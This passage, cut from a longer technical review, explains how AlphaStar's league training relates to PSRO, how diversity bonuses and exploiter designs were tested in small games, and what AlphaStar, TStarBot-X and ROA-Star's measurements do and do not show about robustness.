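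The theorem again assumes a reliable oracle, meaning that the learner always finds a strategy that beats every member. It also assumes strict layers, which the attack on KataGo contradicts. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that there is no simple way to find the size of the widest layer without searching the whole game.

That layer must be huge, because each cycle of $2^{1000}$ or more strategies that Czarnecki and colleagues found in Go and StarCraft has to fit inside a single layer. A league of 900 players could not cover such a layer, so the argument can only apply if training starts well above it, where the layers are much narrower. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that imitating human players provides such a start. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) gives some support for this, as it found that cycles in human games were most common at Elo ratings of about 1300 to 1700,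 well below expert level. But it studied human play, and an exploiter may use strategies that no human would.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove a version without strict layers. They solve the whole game for an equilibrium, group the strategies it uses as the strongest cluster, remove them, and repeat with the rest. If a population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member belongs to a stronger cluster. In the four-move game, the strongest cluster is paper, scissors and T, and rock is alone in the next. If the population is only rock, a learner that adds strategies that beat every member will therefore add paper or T, both from the stronger cluster. But if the population is rock, paper and scissors, no move beats all three, so the learner will never add T. PSRO with an exact oracle would add it, because it only requires a gain against the mixture.

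### How the league differs from PSRO

The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) counts AlphaStar among the successes of algorithms inspired by PSRO. Vinyals and colleagues describe the two methods as related, and say that league training differs in the targets it sets for its approximate best responses. Each role in the league corresponds roughly to a different choice of mixture:

| Role | Opponents it responds to | Nearest equivalent in PSRO |
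|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents, and past players weighted towards those that beat it | Self-play combined with a weighted form of fictitious play |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their snapshots while it is still weak | All the weight on the newest policies |
| League exploiter | All frozen players, weighted towards those that beat it | A mixture of the whole population |

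None of these mixtures is an equilibrium of the league's payoff table, because PFSP weights opponents by the learner's own results. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, used both league training and PSRO to train teams for a football video game. They note that a main agent tries to beat everyone in the population, while a PSRO policy responds only to the subset that the equilibrium selects.

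An agent can beat everyone in the league and still be exploitable. Suppose the league contains rock, paper and scissors, and a fourth move, T, beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. If the main agent plays paper 2/9 of the time, scissors 4/9 and T 3/9, it gains 1/9 on average against each league member, the most any agent can guarantee against all three. But an opponent that always plays T gains 2/9 against it. Self-play might correct this, because the agent would do better when it happened to play T. Otherwise, it has no reason to change until an exploiter adds T to the league.

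A league exploiter that found T could not join the league early, because T always loses to paper. It would have to wait for its time limit.

PSRO also keeps the opponents fixed while it trains a response. Lanctot and colleagues explain that this makes the task an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with a best response that doesn't change. In AlphaStar's league, all twelve agents learn at once, so a main exploiter may spend half a day perfecting an attack on a habit that the main agents are already losing. League exploiters face only frozen players, but the league adds about 20 of these a day, and the weights for choosing among them keep changing. Lanctot and colleagues accept a similar compromise in a parallel version of PSRO, where policies train together against slightly outdated copies of each other, which they say trades some accuracy for speed.

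The league also has no equivalent of the double oracle's stopping rule. Its training ended after 44 days, without a test of whether any response could still gain. Each exploiter had limited time to learn and was penalized for departing from human play. Even if all of them had been failing by the end, that would have shown only that attacks were hard to find under those constraints, and a strategy like T could still have existed.

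Finally, PSRO's guarantee, like that of fictitious play, covers only the mixture, whereas a single main agent per race played against humans. When PSRO finds T, it can add T to the final mixture and drop rock. In the league, the exploiter's snapshot is only a training opponent, and the main agent has to learn its own answer to T while keeping its answers to everything else. The convergence proof does not cover how well one neural network can do this.

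## Tests in small games: do added opponents find different weaknesses?

In a small enough game, a computer can work through every line of play and calculate exploitability exactly. Researchers can then measure whether adding a policy to a population makes any difference, which nobody can do in StarCraft. Most of these tests use two card games, Leduc poker and Goofspiel. Leduc poker has a deck of six cards, with three ranks in two suits. In Goofspiel, two players with identical hands bid for a series of prize cards by secretly choosing a card each, and the higher bid takes the prize. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) calculated exact exploitability for Goofspiel with five cards, but with eight cards the game was too large to do this in every round.

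Population exploitability is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture of a population's policies, which is the mixture that Anytime PSRO looks for. Adding a policy can never raise it. If it falls, the new policy has contributed something that no mixture of the old ones could provide.

But a policy can beat the whole population and leave population exploitability unchanged. Suppose the population contains only rock, and a new move W beats rock but loses to paper. Paper beats both, so every mixture of rock and W is still fully exploitable, but W would be a useful training opponent for an agent that always plays rock. Population exploitability measures what a policy adds to PSRO's final mixture, so it can understate the value of an exploiter whose only purpose is to train a main agent.

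### Two measures of variety

Response diversity measures how much a policy's results against a set of opponents differ from other policies' results. Behavioural diversity measures how much its play differs, either in the actions it chooses or in the situations it reaches. Neither measure identifies the weakness that an exploit uses, as an invented StarCraft example shows.

Suppose the main agent has no anti-aircraft towers and no detectors, which it needs to see invisible soldiers. An old snapshot has both, but only beside its workers. Three exploiters play against them, and 1 means that the exploiter wins:

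| Exploiter | Main agent | Old snapshot | Main agent after adding detectors | Main agent after adding towers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible soldiers raid the workers | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Invisible soldiers attack the army | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Aircraft raid the workers | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Only the main agent and the old snapshot are in the population. The last two columns show what would happen after each repair.

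The two invisible attacks get different results against the population and their soldiers go to different places, so they count as different under both response diversity and behavioural diversity. But they exploit the same weakness, since detectors stop both. The two raids on the workers get identical results against the population, so they count as duplicates under response diversity, although each needs a different fix. They count as different under behavioural diversity because the exploiters build different units.

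Response diversity would distinguish the two raids if the population included one of the repaired agents, so the result depends on which opponents are available. Behavioural diversity is flawed because it also counts differences that don't matter. For example, the attackers that beat KataGo with nine variations on a ring of stones would probably have scored well on it.

### Rewarding a policy for being different

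Most methods add a bonus for diversity when PSRO searches for a best response. If $\sigma$ is the mixture of opponents and $\Pi$ is the population, the new policy tries to achieve

$$\max_{\pi'} \; \big[\, u(\pi', \sigma) + \lambda \, d(\pi', \Pi) \,\big],$$

where $d$ measures how different the policy is from the population and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus. When $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary PSRO.

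In their 2019 paper on open-ended learning, Balduzzi and colleagues changed the opponents instead. Their method, rectified Nash response, trains each policy that the equilibrium uses only against policies that it beats or draws with. They wanted variety that affects results, not "agents that lose in new and surprising ways". In two games where players divide limited resources among several contests, the method outperformed PSRO with equilibrium weights, and both greatly outperformed self-play. PSRO did about as well with equal weights as with equilibrium weights.

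Ignoring losses can end the search too early. In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) add a fourth move, X, to rock-paper-scissors. X gains 0.4 against each of the other moves. Once the population contains rock, paper and scissors, ordinary PSRO trains against an even mixture of them. X gains 0.4 against that mixture and the other moves gain nothing, so PSRO finds X. In the rectified method, rock trains only against rock and scissors. Rock averages 0.5 against that pair, which is more than X's 0.4, so training returns rock again. The same happens with paper and scissors. X never joins the population, so the population's mixture remains exploitable by 0.4.

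Perez Nieves and colleagues propose a response measure that works like a soft count of the distinct sets of results in a population. They write each policy's results against the opponents as a row of a matrix $M$ and calculate

$$\text{diversity} = \sum_k \frac{\ell_k}{1 + \ell_k},$$

where the $\ell_k$ are the eigenvalues of $MM^{\top}$. Two policies with identical rows score little more than one alone, while rows at right angles count separately. In the StarCraft example, the invisible raid on the workers scores 0.67 by itself. Adding the invisible attack on the army raises the score to 1.33, but adding the aircraft raises it only to 0.8. The measure therefore prefers the exploiter that repeats a known weakness to the one that uses a new weakness.

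Despite this problem, the measure worked well as a training bonus. Perez Nieves and colleagues report that, across tens of games with strong cycles, training with the bonus led to exploitability at least as low as that of existing PSRO methods, and lower in most games.

They also prove that maximising the measure enlarges the population's gamescape, the set of all results that mixtures of its policies can produce against the opponents. In *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) reward a new policy directly for the distance between its results and the gamescape. They add a behavioural bonus based on a comparison between the situations and actions that occur under the new policy and those that occur under the current mixture.

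### When new results are worse results

Yao and colleagues prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering population exploitability. In one of their examples, the first player can choose rock, paper, scissors or an upgraded version of each, which wins where the ordinary move would draw. The second player has only the ordinary moves. The first player's population contains scissors, upgraded rock and upgraded paper, and the second player's contains rock and paper. The first player can add one of two candidates:

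| Candidate | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half rock, half upgraded rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Upgraded scissors gets the same results against rock and paper as ordinary scissors, so it doesn't enlarge the gamescape. The other candidate enlarges it, but only by doing badly: it loses to paper as often as upgraded rock does, and wins less against rock.

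The first player should choose upgraded scissors. Before either candidate is added, the best mixture in the population guarantees the first player an average of 1/5 against any opponent. Adding upgraded scissors raises this guarantee to 1/3, the value of the full game, so nothing is left to exploit. Adding the other candidate leaves it at 1/5. A bonus for unusual results can therefore train a policy to lose. Yao and colleagues suspect that this is why Liu, Jia and colleagues switch on their gamescape bonus only later in training.

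Their own method, PSD-PSRO, uses a behavioural bonus. It measures the distance from the new policy to the nearest mixture of existing ones:

$$d(\pi', \Pi) = \min_{\sigma' \text{ over } \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_s \big[\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi'(s) \,\|\, \sigma'(s)\big) \,\big].$$

Here $s$ is a situation the policy meets in play, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. AlphaStar uses this divergence to keep agents close to human play, whereas PSD-PSRO uses it to reward a policy for moving away from the population. A policy that repeats a mixture of old policies earns no bonus. Finding the nearest mixture exactly takes a lot of computation, so in practice the method samples some mixtures and uses the closest.

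Yao and colleagues prove that if every search finds the true optimum, PSD-PSRO stops only at an equilibrium, as ordinary PSRO does. The proof does not show that policies farther from the population are more useful. For example, a policy that always resigns could be far from every policy in the population and still not reduce the population's exploitability.

### How much diversity helps

Yao and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ in Leduc poker and in a game where each strategy is a point on a plane with seven humps. To do well in the second game, a population has to cover all the humps. The final exploitability was lowest at moderate weights:

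| Weight of the diversity bonus | Seven-hump game | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary PSRO) | 0.409 | 0.590 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.412 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.664 |

Ordinary PSRO got stuck in the seven-hump game, and the bonus removed about 96% of its exploitability. Even a weight of 50 gave an exploitability of 0.082, far lower than with no bonus. In Leduc poker, the best weight was 0.5, which reduced exploitability by about 40%, to 0.356. A weight of 5 gave no benefit there and may have done harm, but the three runs varied too much to be sure. The best weight differs between games, and Yao and colleagues offer no rule for choosing it in advance.

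They also tested PSD-PSRO on larger games. In Goofspiel with eight cards, its final mixture won 58% of games against ordinary PSRO's and 64% against rectified Nash response's, though these win rates don't show which mixture is less exploitable. Rectified Nash response won only 39% of games against ordinary PSRO, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues found that it did better than PSRO in their resource games.

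A later comparison gives less support to diversity. Zhang and colleagues ran PSRO with and without the PSD-PSRO bonus on 13-card Goofspiel, using four different rules for choosing the mixture. These are their estimates of population exploitability early in training, at 19 million steps, and at the end, at 154 million:

| Rule for choosing the mixture | Early, no bonus | Early, with bonus | End, no bonus | End, with bonus |
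|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Equilibrium with minimum probabilities | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| AlphaRank (a ranking based on evolutionary dynamics) | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

Early in training, the bonus made the population more exploitable under all four rules. By the end, it had clearly helped with equal weights and with minimum probabilities, but the differences under the other two rules were within the variation between runs. The bonus probably hurt early on because a policy trained partly to be different uses less of its limited training to learn to win.

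*Simulation-Free PSRO* also reports mixed results. It argues against response diversity because of the gamescape problem that Yao and colleagues identified, and because response diversity needs PSRO's table of results, which takes many games to fill in. With four players and ten policies each, filling in the latest entries at 1,000 games apiece takes about 3.4 million games, while training a single best response takes only about 10,000. Behavioural diversity doesn't need the table, so the paper's method uses the PSD-PSRO bonus in Leduc poker, where it ends with slightly lower exploitability than PSD-PSRO itself. The bonus gave no improvement in Goofspiel, and the paper leaves it out there, suggesting only that something about the game may be responsible.

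The method in *Simulation-Free PSRO* also limits the population to about 30 policies. When a new policy joins, it drops a weak one, judging strength by a rough table of results from training games. Removing the limit significantly increased exploitability in Leduc poker, and so did dropping policies at random. With a fixed training budget, each extra opponent leaves fewer games for practice against the others. A larger population can therefore produce weaker responses, even though its best possible mixture of policies is at least as good as that of the smaller one.

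### Choosing policies by what they add

Zhang and colleagues' Global PSRO tests whether a new policy improves the population instead of rewarding it for being different. Each round has two phases. In the exploration phase, the method creates several mixtures of the current population, one from a standard rule such as equilibrium and the rest at random. It then trains a candidate response to each mixture with a single network that takes the mixture as an input, so the candidates share most of their learning.

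In the evaluation phase, the method temporarily adds each candidate to the population. It then looks for the least exploitable mixture of the enlarged population as Anytime PSRO does, with a second network as the opponent. The candidate whose mixture has the lowest estimated exploitability joins the population, along with the opponent trained against it. If the mixture hardly uses a candidate, the method raises that candidate's exploitability score, because a low estimate is then weak evidence about the candidate itself.

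In 13-card Goofspiel, Global PSRO reduced estimated exploitability to 0.046, compared with 0.193 for ordinary PSRO and 0.149 for the best version with the diversity bonus. Every method used the same number of training steps, counting those Global PSRO used to evaluate candidates. These figures are again estimates from trained opponents. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game than Leduc, ordinary PSRO did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better.

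Zhang and colleagues also found that performance suffered most when they picked at random among the same varied candidates or when they generated only the standard candidate. The method thus needed both a range of candidates and a way to tell which were useful. Adding the PSD-PSRO bonus to the exploration phase helped most in Leduc poker and had small or inconsistent effects elsewhere.

Even a large fall in exploitability doesn't show that a candidate used a new weakness. In Go, for example, two candidates might each help against a different size of ring, so both would lower exploitability while addressing the same underlying fault. To tell whether the weaknesses differ, researchers would need to know why each policy wins.

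### Opponents written as code

Neural networks make this difficult, so *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with short programs that people can read. In each round of PSRO, a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules of the game and a description of the current opponents, and writes a program to beat them. In some versions, the model then revises the program based on its score.

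Hennes and colleagues tested this on matches of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs, most of them from past competitions. Random play is safe in this game but gains nothing from predictable opponents, so they report both the average score and the worst loss to any of the 43 programs. They call the worst loss exploitability, although a new opponent could beat the agent by more.

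The version that used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly mutates programs and keeps the best, had the smallest worst loss. It lost to its hardest opponent by 25 points on average, compared with 423 for PSRO with neural networks. But its average score was 51, while a simpler version that revised one program at a time averaged 160 and had a worst loss of 38. In repeated Leduc poker, AlphaEvolve had both the best average and the smallest worst loss of the versions that used a language model.

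Describing the opponents to the model greatly reduced its worst loss but barely changed its average. When the model wrote each program in a single attempt without descriptions of the opponents, it averaged 135 points and its worst loss was 614. With descriptions, it averaged 130 points and its worst loss was 67.

The model also generally did better when its prompt listed the five programs with the most weight in PSRO's equilibrium than when it listed only programs above a minimum weight. The equilibrium often gives nearly all its weight to the newest program, so a prompt with a minimum weight may contain just one. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the model then writes a narrow answer that beats this program but fails against others. The results fit their explanation, though they did not test it directly. Any exploiter that trains against too few opponents also risks learning a narrow answer.

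Because the programs are readable, a researcher can see what each one exploits. One of the best poker programs estimates its opponent's folding rate and bluffs more when that rate is high. One of the rock-paper-scissors programs uses 32 methods to predict the opponent's next move and relies mainly on those that have worked recently. Researchers could use such code to sort exploits by the weakness they target, which neither diversity measure does. Hennes and colleagues examined individual programs but did not count the weaknesses those programs exploited.

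### From card games to StarCraft

The closest of these tests to AlphaStar is AlphaStar888, a game based on a table of results between 888 policies from DeepMind's StarCraft training. Each player's only move is to choose a policy, and the table gives the result. Yao et al. report that PSD-PSRO reached lower exploitability in this game than five other PSRO methods, including those of Balduzzi et al., Perez Nieves et al. and Liu et al.

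But AlphaStar888 contains only StarCraft policies that DeepMind's training had already found, so it tests how well a method chooses among them, not whether the method would discover new ones.

Weaknesses are also much easier to find in the card games. In Leduc poker, Yao and colleagues trained each response for 20,000 games, which can be enough to come reasonably close to a best response. In StarCraft, a main exploiter can train for a day and still miss a strategy that requires a long sequence of correct actions. A diversity bonus could lead it to try unfamiliar play, but we can't tell from the small games whether it would learn to play the new strategy well enough to win.

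Behavioural distance may also be less informative in StarCraft, where many actions differ only in ways that don't affect the result, such as placing a building slightly to the left. An exploiter could earn a large bonus for such differences while repeating the same attack. A designer can avoid this by specifying in advance which differences matter, as some later leagues do when they give their exploiters explicit goals.

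## What AlphaStar's own measurements show

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in StarCraft, so Vinyals and colleagues looked for indirect signs of it. They trained small leagues with and without exploiters, and analysed games between players in the full 44-day league. Their tests of AlphaStar's components used about 20 million games, and the analysis of the full league used about 130 million. With that many games, the win rates are precise, but another training run might have turned out differently.

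### Leagues with and without exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes part of a system to see how much that part contributes. They compared a league with only main agents, one that added main exploiters, and one that added league exploiters as well. The leagues used a single map, played only Protoss against Protoss, and stopped after 10 billion steps. They then rated the main agents against a fixed set of test opponents, using 11,000 games for each rating. They also calculated relative population performance, which compares whole leagues.

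| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating by 153 points, and adding league exploiters raised it by another 131. The paper's Elo formula uses $e$ where the standard one uses 10, so the same rating gap implies a lower win rate for the stronger agent. Under the paper's formula, the total difference of 284 points means the agent trained with both kinds of exploiters should beat the one trained without any in about 67% of games, compared with 84% under the standard formula.

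These gains are the most direct evidence that exploiters help main agents, but the first is more convincing than the second. The test set contained 57 agents: 20 early Protoss main agents from the full league, 20 early Protoss league exploiters, and 17 agents trained separately on particular strategies. It contained no main exploiters, so the first gain cannot come from practice against the same type of opponent. The second gain might come from such practice, because over a third of the test opponents were league exploiters, and a single rating does not show whether the agent also improved against the other opponents.

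Extra computation could explain part of both gains. If each agent trained for 10 billion steps, the leagues with more agents used more computation in total, and their main agents played a wider range of opponents. A fairer comparison would have used a league with extra main agents in place of the exploiters.

The three leagues also ran only briefly, since 10 billion steps take about two and a half days at AlphaStar's usual speed. Under the full league's rules, a main exploiter that always ran to its time limit would have completed only two attempts in that time, and a league exploiter would have added five snapshots. The results suggest that even a few exploiters help early on, when main agents probably still have many obvious weaknesses. They don't show whether exploiters were still finding new weaknesses in the sixth week.

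Human data raised the rating more than exploiters did. In the same setup, main agents that used human games only to train their starting policy reached a rating of 1020. Adding a penalty for departing from human play raised this to 1400, and adding rewards for following human strategies raised it to 1540. Together, the two additions were worth 520 points, nearly twice what the exploiters added.

Another of these comparisons shows that agents can forget how to beat some earlier strategies with little effect on their Elo ratings. Main agents trained by self-play alone reached 1519, almost as high as the 1540 of agents that split their games between self-play and PFSP. But when Vinyals and colleagues tracked each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, the self-play agents averaged 46% over training, while the agents that used both methods averaged 71%.

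### What relative population performance compares

Relative population performance is one league's expected score against another when each side chooses its best mixture of players. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that player $i$ of league $A$ beats player $j$ of league $B$, then

$$\text{RPP}(A, B) = \sum_{i,j} p_i \, P_{ij} \, q_j,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the equilibrium mixtures of the game in which each side picks one player from its own league. A score above 50% means that league $A$ has the advantage. Balduzzi and colleagues introduced the measure because individual results mean little in a cyclic game.

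Vinyals and colleagues describe relative population performance as a measure of exploitability, but it covers only exploits that some player in the opposing league uses. Suppose one league contains only rock, and another contains rock and paper. The second league plays paper every time and scores 100%. This strategy is still fully exploitable, because scissors always beats paper. The score does not reflect this, because neither league contains scissors.

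The score also depends on all of a league's players, including its exploiters. If two leagues have equally good main agents, but only one has an exploiter that beats the other's main agents, that league will score higher. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding players to a league can never lower its score against a given opponent. The leagues in the ablation trained separately, so adding exploiters was not guaranteed to raise the score, but the leagues that had them started with a built-in advantage.

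It is also unclear which opponents produced the scores of 6%, 35% and 62%, because Vinyals and colleagues do not name the opposing population. It was probably not one of the three leagues, since a league scores 50% against itself. The rise in scores still suggests that exploiters gave their leagues useful strategies that main agents had not found alone. The Elo ratings are better evidence about the main agents, which were the only agents that went on to play humans.

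### Opponents kept out of training

The 17 separately trained agents, called validation agents, also served as a test of the full league. Vinyals and colleagues trained them without exploiters and gave each a hand-picked strategy. Some built aircraft early, for example, and others used a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds armed towers close to the opponent's base. The league's main agents never trained against the validation agents.

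The paper's main text says the main agents did better against the validation agents as training went on, but the chart's caption implies the opposite. It defines the rising quantity as the share of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games. The main text is almost certainly right, because the chart's axis reads "Validation strategies beaten (%)" and the caption presents the rise as evidence of robustness, which makes sense only if the main agents were winning.

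This result is better evidence of robustness than wins against the league's own exploiters, because the main agents could not have memorised answers to these opponents. However, an agent that gets stronger overall will beat more of any fixed set of opponents. The opponents' strategies were also not entirely new, since the main agents practised human openings throughout training.

Unlike exploiters, the validation agents did not search for weaknesses in the main agents. The test can also miss partial failures, since it counts a strategy as beaten even if that strategy wins 70 of the 160 games.

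### Why main exploiters did worse over time

Vinyals and colleagues report that the main exploiters' performance fell during training, which they take as another sign that the main agents became more robust. If attacks that once worked stop working, training may well have fixed the weaknesses they exploited.

But the chart behind this claim shows each player's Elo rating against the entire league, not its win rate against the main agents. A main exploiter that always beat all three current main agents but lost to nearly everyone else would succeed completely at its task and still have a very low rating. The falling ratings could therefore mean that main exploiters were finding narrower strategies rather than fewer.

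Even if main exploiters did win less often against the main agents, their limited training time could be the reason. Each attempt lasts about a day at most, and by the last week the main agents had trained for about 40 times that long. A main exploiter would never find an exploit that took two days to learn, however badly the main agents handled it.

Timbers and colleagues ran into a similar problem in chess when they trained an attacker against a program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, at several stages of the program's training. The attacker learned to exploit the version trained on 50,000 batches of data, but not those trained on 100,000 or more. They believe it failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The program still could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, so ways to beat it almost certainly existed.

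AlphaStar's main exploiters have some protection against this, because they practise against past snapshots while they are losing to the current agents. But other signs suggest that training time matters. Han and colleagues let some exploiters in their own StarCraft league train for longer. In *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark based on fighting games, exploiters that trained until they stopped improving succeeded in about 94% of games against a league-trained agent.

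AlphaStar's falling ratings fit both explanations. Researchers could distinguish between the two by freezing the main agents from the final week and training exploiters against those agents for much longer than a day.

### How new players displace old ones

Vinyals and colleagues also calculated the equilibrium mixture of the league's players at each point in training. Most of the weight was on recent players. Main agent 40, for example, stayed in the mixture for five days after joining the league, until newer agents completely dominated it. Old players would have kept returning to the mixture if the main agents had been cycling through the same strategies, so the concentration on recent players is good evidence that league training avoided the cycles that self-play can fall into.

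But the equilibrium accounts only for strategies already in the league. In a league of rock and paper, for example, rock looks obsolete until scissors is added. Balduzzi and colleagues make the general point that a seemingly dominated agent may belong to a cycle whose other members are not all in the population.

The chart also lists only main agents, so it does not show how much weight the exploiters received. This matters because an exploiter that beat the newest main agents would probably have some weight in the mixture.

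### Three million cycles

Vinyals and colleagues used the table of results between players to count rock-paper-scissors cycles, which are groups of three players where each beats the next in at least 70% of games. They found around 3,000,000 cycles that include at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents also consistently beat older main agents and exploiters. This suggests that the exploiters tried many strategies and counter-strategies, while the main agents learned to beat them and did not forget how.

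The contrast is smaller than the two counts suggest, because the league has far more groups of three that include an exploiter. At six snapshots a day, about 264 of the league's 888 players were main agents. If the count covers all three races, the possible groups work out as follows:

| Groups of three | Possible groups | Cycles | Share that are cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 3 million | 200 | 1 in 15,000 |
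| At least one exploiter | 113 million | 3 million | 1 in 38 |

Cycles are therefore about 400 times as common when exploiters are involved, which is still a very large difference.

But we can infer little about the number of strategies from the number of cycles. Suppose there were three strategies that beat each other in a cycle, and 144 exploiters used each one. Choosing one exploiter from each group gives $144^3$ cycles, or about 3 million. The league had more than 600 exploiter snapshots, so three strategies could in principle produce the whole count. The real exploiters were surely more varied than that, but we cannot tell from the count how much more.

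The small number of cycles among main agents is also weak evidence that they had no exploitable weaknesses. Each race's main agents are successive versions of the same network. If they all mishandled a certain attack and none of them used it, their games against each other would not reveal the weakness.

Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, linked the same 888 players in a network according to who does well against whom, then grouped those with similar links. Three of the six groups consisted of weak players from early in training. One contained mostly specialised exploiters, and the other two contained mostly league exploiters and main agents, with the main agents generally stronger. When they removed the three weak groups and repeated the analysis, they found a series of progressively stronger agents, plus one outlier that clearly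 beat several of the groups.

The hundreds of exploiters may have found more than a few weaknesses, even though they fall into only a few groups. The groups reflect results, and exploits of different weaknesses can have the same results, as the raids by invisible soldiers and by aircraft did in the earlier example.

*Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) examined the 888 players by stage of training. Its results broadly support the hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues that a game's strategies are shaped like a spinning top, with few cycles among the strongest. But cycles could be rare among the strongest players because few strategies beat them, or because the exploiters missed those that do.

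Omidshafiei and colleagues give a similar warning about all agents trained to win. They found no cycles among seven versions of AlphaGo, but a strongly cyclical structure when they sampled policies of widely varying skill for Go on a 3×3 board. The seven AlphaGo versions include a value-network version and a policy-network version, the two kinds that form a cycle with Zen. A single outside opponent can therefore reveal a cycle that doesn't appear among a developer's own agents, and the same could be true of AlphaStar's main agents.

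### Different armies

The most direct evidence that exploiters varied their play is a chart of the units, excluding workers, that AlphaStar's Protoss agents built over the 44 days. It covers 17 kinds of unit. Unlike the main agents, the exploiters moved quickly through different combinations of units. This makes it unlikely that they all repeated one attack, and it gave the main agents a wider range of armies to practise against.

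Some of this variety may come from the resets. An exploiter that goes back to imitating human players can change its army sharply without having found a new way to win.

Different armies can also exploit the same weakness. A main agent without anti-aircraft defences could lose to either Void Rays or Carriers, which are both Protoss aircraft. An exploiter could also use Stalkers, a common ground unit, either to overwhelm the opponent in the first few minutes or to raid a distant base much later. These attacks need different defences, but the chart would show the same unit for both. To find out which exploits share a weakness, researchers could train a main agent to beat one exploiter and then check which of the others still beat it.

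## Later leagues with redesigned exploiters

The ratings of AlphaStar's main exploiters fell during training, either because the main agents had few weaknesses left or because each exploiter had too little time to find one. Later teams rebuilt the league on smaller budgets, saw their exploiters fail, and changed where exploiters start, what they aim for or what they are rewarded for. None of these changes should help much if exploiters fail only because no weaknesses remain.

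### Exploiters that cannot catch up

Han and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league for one race, Zerg, on a single map. Their system learned from games at about one-thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. The league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks using cheap ground units, and few other units appeared anywhere in the league.

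They trace much of the problem to the resets. An exploiter that resets to a policy that imitates humans has to catch up with a main agent that has kept training. At AlphaStar's limit of 4 billion steps, one attempt would have taken more than ten days on their hardware. With a shorter limit, the exploiters were too weak to challenge the main agent and fell further behind as it improved. The policy they reset to was also weaker than AlphaStar's.

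Their system, TStarBot-X, adds three kinds of exploiter that differ in where they start again:

| Exploiter | Policy it returns to |
|---|---|
| Specific | One of six policies trained further on human games that feature a particular unit or strategy |
| Evolutionary | The past evolutionary exploiter that does best against the current main agent |
| Adaptive evolutionary | A past exploiter that wins 20% to 50% of games against the main agent, or its original starting policy if there is none |

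Under the adaptive rule, a new exploiter continues from a past one that the main agent already beats in most games. Suppose one past exploiter beats the main agent in 60% of games and another in 40%. The new exploiter continues from the second, because the main agent can still learn from playing the first. Once the main agent wins most of its games against the first, that exploiter also qualifies, and a successor can look for a way around the main agent's new defence. The plain evolutionary rule always continues from the strongest exploiter. In trials, it could add several strong exploiters with similar strategies in quick succession, and Han and colleagues left it out of their full league.

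The researchers compared the redesigned league with their own copy of AlphaStar's after seven days of training. Both leagues gave exploiters the same number of processors, but the new one divided them among eight exploiters instead of four. The two leagues had almost equal relative population performance when all their agents played, but the new league was clearly ahead when only the main agents did. Its exploiters also built a much wider range of units. The weaker but more varied exploiters therefore seem to have trained a better main agent.

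Some of that variety came directly from the design. An exploiter that starts from games with Lurkers, which attack from underground, will probably build Lurkers whether or not the main agent handles them badly. The comparison changed both the starting policies and the reset rule, so it does not show which of them helped.

TStarBot-X's full league ran for 57 days and stored 583 policies. On the last day, the main agent won more than half its games against nearly all of them, but a few of the newest exploiters still beat it. Exploiters can therefore keep finding successful attacks after eight weeks if they don't have to start from the beginning each time. This supports the view that AlphaStar's exploiters ran short of time, but the evidence is indirect because TStarBot-X's main agent had much less training than AlphaStar's and probably had more weaknesses left to find.

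Han and colleagues also found that main agents were slow to learn how to fix some weaknesses. A Zerg player can counter Mutalisks, which fly, with Hydralisks, but must first upgrade the main base and then construct a special building. Each of these decisions may come up once in a game of several thousand steps, so trial and error seldom finds the whole sequence. The researchers wrote six rules for such situations and trained the main agent to follow them. The agent then used these responses more often, although its relative population performance rose only slightly.

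### Goals drawn from human strategies

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a second Tencent team, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss and trained it for ten days. The league's exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent. The team suspected that searching freely through all possible strategies becomes too hard once the main agent is strong. So in their own system, ROA-Star, most exploiters pursue a particular human strategy.

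ROA-Star's main agent practises strategies taken from human games, as AlphaStar's main agents did. Huang and colleagues sorted about 121,000 human games into groups with similar build orders and sampled the groups equally to get 193 strategies. As the main agent practises these, the league records how often it wins with each one and how far its actual build order strays from the target. At each reset, an exploiter takes one of three forms:

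| Exploiter | Share of resets | Strategy it pursues | Starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | 20% | None | Trained on human games |
| Exploitative | 30% | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most often | Current main agent |
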